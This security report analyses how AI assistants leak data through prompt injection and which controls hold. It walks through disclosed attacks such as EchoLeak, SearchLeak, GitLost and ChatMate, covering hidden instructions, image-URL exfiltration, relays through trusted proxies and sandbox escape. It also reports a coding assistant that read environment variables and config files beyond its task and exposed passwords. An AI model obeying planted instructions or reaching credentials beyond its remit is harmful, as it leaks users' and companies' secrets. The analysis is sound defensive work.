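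A link normally sends a request only when someone clicks it. But the security company PromptArmor notes that Slack and Telegram fetch links in messages to show previews, which sends the same request without a click. An assistant that is safe in its own chat window can therefore start leaking data when a company connects it to Slack. Willison (2024) writes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an application can turn off previews for the messages it posts to Slack.

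An agent that browses the web can leak data in the same way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends its full address to the website, which commonly records it. OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, tries to detect requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects one, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try something else.

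In the check that Gend's *AI agent link safety* describes, the agent can open an address automatically only if an independent web index already contains that exact address. An address containing Anna's salary wouldn't be in the index, because nobody would have published it. New pages and personal links, such as parcel-tracking links, would often fail the check too.

Opening a public address can still leak information if an attacker has set up a code in which different pages have different meanings. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. This would make such codes less practical but not impossible.

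A rate limit also restricts how much an attacker can learn. An agent that makes k visits, each to one of M pages, can convey at most k log₂ M bits through its choice of pages. Ten visits among 1,000 pages could convey about 100 bits. A random 40-character key of letters and digits contains about 238 bits, but a salary can be encoded in only 17. Rate limits are therefore more useful against bulk exports and leaks of long keys than against the leak of a single short fact. They also obstruct legitimate research that involves reading dozens of pages.

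### Why an allowed destination can still leak data

An agent that can run programs can send data out without showing anyone a link, so its network connections need limits too. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox, a restricted environment, for commands run by its coding agent Claude Code. The user defines which files and network domains the commands can access, and the operating system enforces those limits. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each domain against an allow-list and prompts the user about new ones.

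An allow-list can prevent the agent from contacting an attacker's own server, but it usually doesn't examine the data being sent. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, warns that allowing github.com also allows access to anything its users have put there. If an agent needs that site to download code, a planted instruction could make it upload salaries to the attacker's account on the same site. Anthropic gives a similar warning and adds that attackers can sometimes use domain fronting, which disguises a request to a forbidden site as one to an allowed site.

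A narrower list of allowed domains is safer but takes more work. Docker's *Policies* offers a Balanced setting that allows AI providers, code hosts and services that distribute software packages, and a Locked Down setting that allows nothing until someone adds it. Small mistakes can break legitimate work, because covering both a domain and its subdomains takes two rules, such as example.com and *.example.com.

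If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic, though an administrator can change this. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools or its connections to other services, so Anthropic lists alternatives that isolate the whole program. It warns that even with these, any data the agent can read could leak if network access is allowed.

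### Email, tool arguments and shared documents

A domain allow-list does little to control email, because the company's mail server must deliver messages to outsiders. As with invoice lookups, the application should take the recipient of a ticket reply from the ticket system, not from the model. This prevents the assistant from adding an unknown recipient, but also from making useful exceptions, such as copying in the customer's accountant.

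Any tool argument can carry data. If the assistant looks up a company in an outside database, the search terms go to whoever runs that database. A planted instruction could make the assistant add a salary to those terms. The application can restrict the argument to a customer number or a choice from a fixed list, but then the assistant can't make more flexible searches.

An assistant can leak data by writing to a shared place, even if the write stays inside the company's network. It might add salaries to a wiki page that every employee can read, or to a ticket comment that the customer can see. Before each write, the application should check that everyone who can read the page or comment is allowed to see the data, just as it does for the recipients of a message.

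### Asking a person

Human approval can handle cases that no rule anticipated, but only if the person notices the problem. The approval prompt should show the destination and the exact data, because a person can't judge a request labelled only "send update". Even then, an encoded salary may look harmless, and frequent prompts cause fatigue. Stan Ventures' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Link Access After Data Leak Risk* presents this fatigue as a reason OpenAI chose the public-address check over a strict allow-list.

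| Control | Most useful against | What it breaks | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking images and previews | Leaks that need no click | Outside charts, photographs and previews | Data in a link that the user clicks |
| Public-address check | Secrets written into an address | New pages and personal links | A message in the choice of public pages |
| Domain allow-list | Requests to an attacker's own server | Sites that nobody has added | Uploads to a shared site on the list |
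| Rate limit | Bulk exports and long keys | Research across many pages | Short facts |
| Human approval | Unexpected recipients and readable secrets | Fast or unattended work | Codes, and requests approved out of habit |

A company can enforce these controls only on systems it runs. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, an attack may leave no trace on the company's network, as researchers said of the one covered in The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. The company has to rely on the provider's egress controls or avoid giving the agent access to the secret.

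## What held and what failed in disclosed attacks on deployed assistants

Since 2025, security researchers have published attacks on assistants that companies and the public were already using. Each shows how access checks, filters and egress controls worked in a real product. Four points are useful for comparing the cases: how untrusted text got in, what the assistant was allowed to read, which controls outside the model were missing, bypassed or effective, and what the vendor changed.

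Most of these attacks targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot (which searches a company's email, files and chats), the consumer version of Copilot, or AI agents on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store code. Many have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### Trusted services that passed on the data

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security found. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot's search retrieved part of the email. Instructions in that part made the model put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image without a click, which sent the information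 out.

The email was long and covered several common office subjects under separate headings, so that questions on many topics would retrieve some part of it. Copilot could also search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. Permission checks did not block these searches, because the employee was allowed to read all of this material.

Microsoft's first defence was a classifier that looked for prompt injections. It missed the email because the instructions were written as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A second filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed some of the ways to write them in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email included an instruction not to cite it.

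The last control was a content security policy, a list of sites from which a web page may load images. The browser enforces this list whatever the model writes, and it blocked requests to the attacker's server. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one of these, part of Teams, would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint and required the employee to accept an invitation.

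Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and reports no evidence of malicious use. The fix required no action from customers. Ravia argues that customers couldn't have prevented the attack, because no administrator setting would have stopped it. A company could still have limited the damage by giving each employee access to fewer files.

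Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, and *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, makes a similar claim. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, described the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The image route was already known, since Willison had written about it in ChatGPT in 2023. Microsoft had built defences against it, but the attack succeeded through gaps in them.

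A year later, the security company Varonis found almost the same gap elsewhere in Copilot. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains text for Copilot's enterprise search box, and Copilot treats that text as instructions. Copilot can search everything the employee can, including email, calendar entries and shared files. Varonis had it put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines often contain login codes, so one alone could help an attacker get into another account.

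Copilot had an output filter that turned HTML in an answer into harmless plain text, but the filter ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested an image in the answer before the filter ran. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, whose image search fetches any image address it receives. Bing therefore passed the email title on to the attacker's server.

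CamoLeak, disclosed between these two, was an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat in which hidden instructions could expose private code and credentials. VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* reports that the data left through GitHub's own image proxy, a service that loads external images on the user's behalf. GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

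In all three cases, a trusted service relayed the secret. This is worse than allowing a site where an attacker can open an account, because the service forwards the request to any server the attacker chooses. Varonis recommends checking allow-lists for every domain that fetches URLs on request. That could take Microsoft a long time, because its list for Copilot had dozens of entries when Aim examined it. Users lose images under GitHub's remedy, but it doesn't depend on finding every such service.

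Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and patched it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical severity scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Safeguards that covered only the first step

SearchLeak reused a technique from Reprompt, which Varonis had disclosed in January 2026. In both attacks, the malicious text arrived in a link and entered Copilot as if the user had typed it. Defences that mark documents and web pages as untrusted would not have helped, because the application presented the attacker's words as the user's question. A simple control would be to put the text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, although some users would press it without reading the text.

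Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News reports that Copilot's safeguard against data leaks applied only to the initial request, so the researchers told it to perform each action twice, and the second attempt succeeded. Copilot then collected further instructions from the attacker's server, which could choose each one based on the previous answer, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would request. For example, the attacker might first ask which files the user had opened that day and then ask about the most interesting one.

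The safeguard needed to cover the whole session, as did the copying filter that Liu and colleagues tested. Limiting the servers that Copilot could contact would also have cut off the later instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which had not affected business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News. Varonis was therefore surprised to find that the same kind of link worked in the enterprise search.

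In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a third attack that began with a link to Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the researchers found the attack largely by talking to Copilot. It gave a reason whenever it refused a request, and the researchers used those reasons to map its safeguards. An adaptive attacker gains much less from probing a permission check, because knowing that a file is restricted to the finance group doesn't add the attacker to that group.

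The basic attack could expose anything the user had told Copilot. If the user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, it could also expose the contents of those accounts, including passwords in emails. A separate flaw let a web page add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Changing passwords, the usual response to a leak, did not remove those instructions, and neither did setting up the device again, so the user would also have to inspect and clear the memory. An application could prevent this by refusing to save anything to memory while it processes untrusted text.

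Microsoft learned of CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301, severity 8.8) in December 2025 and fixed it in mid-August 2026, about eight months later. The EchoLeak patch took about four months. Varonis found no evidence that CoSnitch had been abused. TechRadar could only speculate about what Microsoft changed, so it is hard for other developers to learn from the fix.

The Hacker News also describes a memory attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak. It could send data out one character at a time by opening addresses the attacker had prepared, one for each letter, digit and space. Sending a six-digit salary would take only six requests, so a rate limit would do little to stop it.

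Human approval has failed in a similar demonstration. The Lies-in-the-Loop attack, which affected Claude Code and Copilot Chat in VS Code, exploits users' trust in confirmation prompts to get them to approve malicious code. Such prompts are safer if the application writes them directly from the pending command, because a description written by the model may include the attacker's wording.

### A token left within the agent's reach

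Developers on GitHub keep each project's code in a repository and discuss problems in posts called issues. Anyone can post an issue in most public repositories, so issues are untrusted text, like the customer's ticket in the earlier example.

In RoguePilot, an attack on GitHub Copilot that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, the attacker could hide instructions in a GitHub issue, inside a comment that the web page didn't display. According to The Hacker News, when a developer opened the issue in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment, Copilot automatically received its text as a prompt. Copilot would then open a file containing the environment's GitHub token and send the token out in a request for a remote file. With that token, the attacker could take control of the repository.

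No control stopped the agent from reading the file that held the token, or stopped the environment from sending a request to the attacker's server. A broker of the kind Kenney and colleagues tested would have prevented the agent from reading the token. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

A related attack, Comment and Control, didn't need an outside server. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used text in GitHub posts to make three companies' coding agents reveal keys and tokens. The agents could publish these in an ordinary GitHub comment or code change, where the attacker could read them. Blocking unfamiliar domains doesn't prevent this, because the agents are meant to post comments on GitHub.

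### GitLost and the permitted comment

GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, extracted data by the same route. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let a developer describe a task in plain language for an AI agent to carry out when a specified event occurs. It is the most informative of these cases because GitHub had put non-model controls around the agent and the researchers published their configuration.

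Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in which an agent ran whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue and posted a public comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a message from a sales executive and contained a short list of questions, one of them about a file in a private repository. The agent answered all of them, publishing the file. The file contained only a title and a short description, but the agent could have published anything else it could read.

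mcp.directory's *GitLost* examines the configuration and finds that several controls worked as intended. The agent had a read-only token, so it couldn't have altered the private repository. A separate gateway held the token, so the agent couldn't reveal it. The agent could not write to GitHub directly, and the only action it could propose was a single comment. The leak occurred in that comment. The configuration restricted which action the agent could take and did not check whether the text of the comment came from a private source. The network firewall was irrelevant, because the text never left GitHub.

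The safeguard that failed to catch the request was one that judged wording, but the accounts differ on which one it was. Levi reports that after repeated attempts, adding one ordinary linking word made the model answer instead of refusing. mcp.directory attributes the bypass to the threat-detection job, which scans the agent's proposed output before GitHub publishes it.

GitHub also has an integrity filter, which removes posts by people without enough standing in a project before the agent reads them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a program outside the model labels each post according to its author's role and compares the label with a minimum. GitHub documents a default minimum of "approved" for public repositories. The filter is a promising defence against planted issues, and mcp.directory says it was active during the attack.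 But the researchers ran the test on their own repository and assigned the issue themselves. If they also wrote the issue from an account with rights in that repository, the filter should have let it through, and the test is weak evidence of how the filter handles an issue from a stranger.

Some developers argued that GitLost wasn't a vulnerability in GitHub. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a workflow can't read other repositories by default. Someone has to create a token with wider access and add it to the workflow, as the researchers did. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* also blames excessive permissions, combined with a guardrail that an attacker's wording could bypass. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some organisations probably use one broad token for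 convenience.

The critics are right about the default, and nobody has counted how many organisations change it. But the mistake would be easy to miss, because the workflow's own file listed permissions for only the public repository, while the wider access came from a token configured elsewhere. GitHub's list of allowed repositories also defaults to "all", so it doesn't narrow a broad token unless a developer edits it.

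Bhatt and colleagues' rule would have prevented the leak even with the broad token. Anyone can read a comment in a public repository, so the rule would have limited the agent to documents that everyone may read. This limit would rarely hinder the agent's work, because an agent that answers the public seldom has a good reason to consult private code.

GitHub did not fix the code when the attack was disclosed. Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web reported the attack in *‘GitLost’*. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the product's general release on 28 October 2026 added more isolation. The release includes enclaves intended to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories, and developers can require a person to review an action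 before the agent's output is applied. Rojas doesn't connect these changes to GitLost or report any tests of them.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a public issue to make an agent reveal information from its user's private repositories. That agent and the one in GitLost both used GitHub's official server for connecting models to its tools.

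### A sandbox that the attacker had to break

ChatMate, an attack disclosed in August 2026, shows how much harder it is to attack an assistant whose code has no direct network access. Microsoft 365 Copilot can write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox isolated from the network. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how a malicious document led Copilot to run the attacker's code and how that code escaped the sandbox.

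Copilot at first refused to run programs that inspected the sandbox. It judged programs by their apparent purpose, so the researchers disguised the same programs as harmless performance tests, and Copilot usually ran them. Occasionally it examined the hidden code and refused. These refusals made the attack less reliable but did not prevent it.

The network isolation was a stronger obstacle. To get past it, the researchers had to gain administrator rights within the sandbox and then escape to the host machine. They could then send prompts to Copilot in the victim's session, with access to the victim's Microsoft 365 data, and read its full answers before deciding what to ask next. Reprompt gave an attacker similar control without either step, because it used Copilot's normal internet access.

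The model's refusals and the sandbox both eventually failed. An attacker can keep rewording a disguised request until the model accepts it. Escaping the sandbox required flaws in conventional software, which a vendor can fix one by one. Microsoft lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8.

### Passwords exposed without an attacker

An assistant can also collect credentials because it is trying to finish a task. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all the computer's environment variables, exposing working passwords. Over ten sessions, it also repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for live systems and tokens for a personnel system.

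The article is tagged with the security vendor NordLayer and one of its products, so the account may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks. The headline also relies on the assistant's admission, but a model's explanation of its past actions can be wrong. A log of the files it opened would be better evidence. The passwords may not have reached anyone who would misuse them.

The behaviour is still plausible, and the remedies are the same as for program output: scanning the text before the model reads it, or keeping secrets in a vault. Udinmwen writes that agents ignore past warnings. A filter outside the model works the same way in every session, so nobody has to repeat the warning.

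### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out controls that played no part in an attack.

| Case | Untrusted text | What the assistant could read | Missing or bypassed | What held, at least for a time | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from any sender | The employee's email, files and chats | Injection classifier, link filter, image allow-list | Allow-list blocked direct requests to the attacker | Patched after about four months |
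| CamoLeak | Hidden instructions | Private code and credentials | Trusted image proxy forwarded data | None reported | Turned off images |
| Reprompt | Text in a link, then instructions from a server | The user's Copilot data | Leak safeguard covered only the first request | Safeguard on the first request | Fixed |
| RoguePilot | Public issue | Files in the programming environment, including a token | No vault, no effective egress control | None reported | Patched |
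| SearchLeak | Text in a link | The employee's email, calendar and files | Output filter ran too late, image allow-list | Allow-list blocked direct requests to the attacker | Patched |
| GitLost | Public issue | Public and private repositories | Broad token, no check on the source of a comment | Read-only access, token hidden from the agent | No code fix at disclosure, more isolation in October |
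| CoSnitch | Text in a link, web page | Chats and connected apps | Refusals, no effective limit on writing to memory | Some refusals | Fixed after about eight months |
| ChatMate | Document | The victim's Microsoft 365 data | Code safety layer, sandbox | Network isolation, until the escape | Listed as a CVE |
| Coding assistant | None | Environment variables and configuration files | No effective filter for credentials | None reported | Not reported |

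We can't tell from these cases how often any control fails, because researchers rarely publish attacks that a control stopped. Suppose one filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and another stops half. If a researcher attacks each filter until one attempt succeeds and publishes only that attempt, each filter appears in the table as a single failure. Levi mentions repeated attempts against GitHub's guardrails but not how many failed. Permission checks and sandboxes may have prevented many leaks that nobody has written about.

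The cases also don't measure harm to customers, because most are researchers' demonstrations. Some records nevertheless make them sound like thefts. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration". Varonis reports only that it found the flaw and that Microsoft patched it. The OECD's entry on CamoLeak, a comparable finding, refers to a significant risk of harm. A count of such entries would therefore mix discoveries with thefts. A lack of known victims is weak reassurance, though, when the stolen data travels through Microsoft's own services, since the traffic looks normal.

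Most of the companies that found these flaws also sell security products. Ravia writes that existing public guardrails don't address the problem, then recommends Aim's own. Noma sells access control for AI agents. Such companies have a reason to emphasise severity and novelty, but their commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the technical findings, most of which led to a patch. GitLost did not lead to a patch, but Noma published the workflow run and the agent's comment for others to inspect.

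Apart from the coding assistant, every case in the table involves Microsoft or GitHub. Their assistants are widely used and have access to valuable data, which makes them attractive targets for researchers. The Hacker News lists similar weaknesses in products from Google, Notion, Slack and others, so the table can't be used to judge which vendor's assistant is safest.

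## How the controls and the model's own resistance add up

The disclosed attacks show how controls failed, but not how often. Testers can measure how often the model's own resistance fails by using benchmarks that plant thousands of instructions and counting how many the model follows. A developer can then combine that rate with the failure rates of the other controls. The combined rate depends heavily on whether a control that has failed once will fail again.

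### How often current models follow planted instructions

The newest results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were nearly as resistant. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model that companies can run on their own machines. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

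A company that runs its redactor on an open model, as *PRvL* recommends, could choose one that a hostile ticket can easily manipulate.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. But it also tests models privately for AI developers, and it wrote 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model had the worst injection score, so the partnership doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia there.

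In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 5. One benchmark in it used 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked against several models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the others through public services that may have had some.

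OpenAI's own robustness score for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, is harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score counts single attacks, about one in 35 succeeded. A company can't tell from the score what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

Developers also say that older tests have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained a model to find new attacks because its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. PromptArmor claims that the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeed against leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The tracker's 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon contradicts the second claim, unless PromptArmor made it before the tracker appeared.

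### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker with k attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The measured rates are lower than this. The table adds two older results to those for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

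| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, adaptive coding test | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 27 of 40 scenarios |

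The gap probably arises because successful attacks cluster in a few situations. In a separate test, Opus 5 operated a graphical interface in 14 scenarios, and the attacker made 200 attempts at each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and 0.54% on average. The average would understate the risk to a company whose assistant did the vulnerable task.

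The coding test also shows why a low success rate per attempt can mislead. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in almost a third of the scenarios. The test made attacks easier in one respect, because real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it. But Anthropic trained the attacking program against earlier models and then used it on Opus 5, so an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better.

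Results also vary with the kind of work. In a browser, attacks on Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded with Anthropic's auto mode, which inspects incoming tool results and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a possible solution. However, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real work, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result also applies to the model combined with auto mode, not to the model alone.

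A 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues reports that attackers who adapted their methods bypassed published model-level defences. Anthropic cites it as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks for testing. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk, and warns against products that claim to stop injection. The lower attack success rates of 2026 are consistent with his view, because he was writing about whether a guarantee is possible and expected developers to make attacks harder.

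### What a model can judge that a rule can't

A fixed rule needs something definite to check, such as an ACL, a list of recipients or the format of a key. Much of what an assistant reads has none of these. A scanner will probably miss the password in "log in with the usual one, Harbour2009", but a model can tell from the sentence that Harbour2009 is a password and leave it out of its answer.

A model can also take into account the likely reason for a request. The permission check can't stop the customer's ticket from making the finance director's assistant look up salaries, but the model can recognise that a complaint about an invoice is no reason to look them up. It can also distinguish a customer who plausibly wants his accountant copied in from one who asks the assistant to send his invoice history to twenty unrelated addresses, whereas a rule that permits only the address in the ticket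 system would refuse both.

The model's resistance also gives the company time to notice an attack. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would need 500 attempts on average. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may be an early warning. Detection is harder when the attacker puts an instruction on a public web page. Anthropic notes that a single planted text can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attempts may be spread across hundreds of companies that each see only one.

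These judgements are useful where a company has no rule, but they depend on text the attacker may have written, so David C recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

### One password and a hundred attempts

Suppose that the billing password is in a wiki page, and that an attacker plants instructions in tickets to obtain it. The company has a scanner, a permission check, a model that resists most injections and a check on the output. For this example, assume that:

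- the scanner misses 20% of credentials;
- the employee who opens the ticket may read the page, so the permission check doesn't help;
- the model follows 10% of injections;
- the output check misses 50% of leaks.

If the failures are independent, the probability that one attempt leaks the password is

0.20 × 1 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01

It is tempting to treat 100 attempts as 100 draws at this rate, which gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. But the company scanned the page once, before the attack began. If the scanner found the password and the company removed it, no number of tickets can extract it from the index. If the scanner missed it, it is there for every attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The probability of at least one leak in n attempts is therefore

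0.20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

After 100 attempts, the probability that a missed password has leaked is 0.994, and the total probability of a leak is 0.199. More attempts bring the total closer to 0.20 but never above it.

A fully compromised model follows every planted instruction, so one attempt leaks the password with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The table compares the three calculations.

| Attempts | Every failure redrawn each time (wrong here) | Scanner result fixed, model follows 10% | Scanner result fixed, model compromised |
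|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model's resistance reduces the risk from one attempt by a factor of ten, but makes almost no difference to the risk over 100 attempts. A better scanner reduces the risk in both cases. If it missed 10% of credentials instead of 20%, every figure in the last two columns would halve.

A much more resistant model would still help against a patient attacker. If it followed only 0.2% of injections, the rate for single attacks on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark, the total would be about 0.02 after 100 attempts and 0.13 after 1,000. The company would have longer to detect the attack, but the limit would still be 0.20.

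That limit applies to one particular password. In a company with 500 credentials in its index, a scanner with the same miss rate would miss about 100. An attacker who would accept any working credential could be almost certain that the index contains one, but the employee whose assistant reads the ticket may not have access to it. The value of restricting access is clearer here than in the example, where the permission check contributed nothing.

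### Failures that repeat and failures that controls share

A persistent failure stays in place until someone corrects it. Examples include a missed credential, a folder with the wrong ACL, and a trusted site that forwards data to any address. Repeating the attack doesn't create such a failure, but it gives the attacker more chances to find one. The company can search for these failures before an attack and fix those it finds. Correcting an ACL or revoking a password protects against every later attempt.

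A per-attempt failure may or may not recur when the attacker tries again. A model that samples its answers at random can refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time. Limiting the number of attempts and sending alerts after repeated refusals are therefore most useful against per-attempt failures.

Real controls often have both kinds. The example assumed that the output check has an independent 50% chance of catching each leak, but it might instead catch every plain-text password and miss every encoded one. An attacker who discovered this would encode the password, and the risk of one attempt would double to 0.02 because the check would no longer catch any leaks.

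Language can create a similar gap. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked attempts to extract private data in English but allowed 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. An average across languages would understate the risk, because the attacker chooses the language.

The models' failures also seem partly persistent, since successful attacks clustered in certain scenarios. Suppose the attacker can make the model follow an instruction in only 13 of 40 kinds of task, as in Anthropic's coding test. If a task's vulnerability is unrelated to the scanner's result, the chance of a leak for a task chosen at random can't exceed 0.20 × 13/40 = 0.065. But the chance could approach 0.20 if the company's assistant performs one of the vulnerable tasks.

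Multiplying the rates also assumes that the controls fail independently. If a company uses the same pattern scanner on documents and on answers, a password that the scanner missed in a document will usually get past it again in an answer. The output check's miss rate for these passwords would be close to 100%, even if its average were 50%. A different method, such as matching answers against a list of known passwords, would add more protection than a second run of the same scanner.

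The problem is more serious when the same model both redacts and answers. Suppose a hostile ticket disables the redactor 10% of the time and manipulates the answerer 10% of the time. Both would fail together in 1% of cases if the failures were independent, but in 10% if the same wording always worked on both. Using separate calls to the same model doesn't make its weaknesses independent, and two models trained on similar data may also share some of them.

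Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both parts of auto mode independently, because one inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions. The design is sensible, but acting at different points doesn't guarantee that the two parts' failures are statistically independent. A safeguard's effect can also vary by model. In the coding test, checks on incoming tool results cut successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Claude Mythos 5. A company therefore needs to test the combination it will use rather than assume that a reduction measured with one model will hold for another.

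### The controls compared

The table assumes that the answering model follows the attacker's instructions completely. Latency means the delay added to an answer.

| Control | What it still stops | What it assumes | Latency | Lost answers | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check at retrieval | Exposure of documents the user may not read | Correct ACLs, labels and identity | About 19 ms in one test | Few, if the filter runs during the search | Copying permission changes, fixing over-shared files |
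| Permission for every reader | Exposure of documents any known reader may not read | A complete list of readers | Probably close to a permission check | Many that need internal notes | Recipient lists, rules for consent |
| Labels that follow data | Sending data to someone its label excludes | Correct labels, a policy for every tool | Extra model calls in some designs | Many: completion fell from 84% to 50% in one test | High: policies and labels |
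| Redaction before the model reads | Exposure of removed details | A redactor that finds them and resists manipulation | None at query time if done before indexing, otherwise often another model call | Those that need the removed details | Rules, repeated indexing |
| Secret scanning | Exposure of credentials it recognises | Known formats or useful surrounding words | None at query time for stored documents, about 0.2 s in one live test | Those that need strings masked by mistake | Rules, reviewing alerts, changing passwords |
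| Credential vault | Copying of a credential, but not its misuse | Services that don't repeat the credential | An extra step for each request | Few | Permissions and rotation |
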